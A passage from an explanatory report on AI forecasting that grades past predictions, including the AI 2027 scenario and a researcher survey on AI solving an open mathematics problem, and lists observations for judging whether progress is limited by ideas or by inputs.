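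Some forecasts were accurate or too optimistic. In a survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later data suggested 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

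The biggest forecasting error concerned ideas. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the chance of success is constant over time, a 30-year median implies 2.3 per cent a year, or a 4 per cent chance of success by September 2026. AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

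The mistake was probably assuming a constant hazard rate, since the searchers were improving every few months. In the worked example, if the rate starts at 8.7 per cent and grows by a fifth each year instead of staying constant, the chance in the hardest case rises from 35 to 51 per cent. Forecasters should allow for such growth wherever AI can do the searching and somebody can check the answers. They should also record their forecast of spending separately from their forecast of results, so that they can tell later which was wrong.

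### Observations that should change a diagnosis

- The known work is finished but the goal is still out of reach. An idea is almost certainly missing. In the example where search and work run side by side, reaching year 10 without success cuts the chance of meeting the deadline from 86 to 35 per cent.
- Someone demonstrates the missing step at small scale. The field moves towards input-limited, and a surge becomes more valuable from that date.
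- Real inputs double and, after the usual delay, progress is no faster. The field moves towards idea-limited.
- Companies can't spend their budgets because suppliers deliver late. The real pace should come down, but the chance that an idea is missing should stay where it was.
- AI compute grows more slowly and progress slows in proportion. Frontier AI looks more input-limited. If progress holds up for several years, better methods depend less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume.
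- A small team with little money overtakes well-funded rivals by using a new method. The rivals were probably idea-limited, and the field may become input-limited once they copy it.
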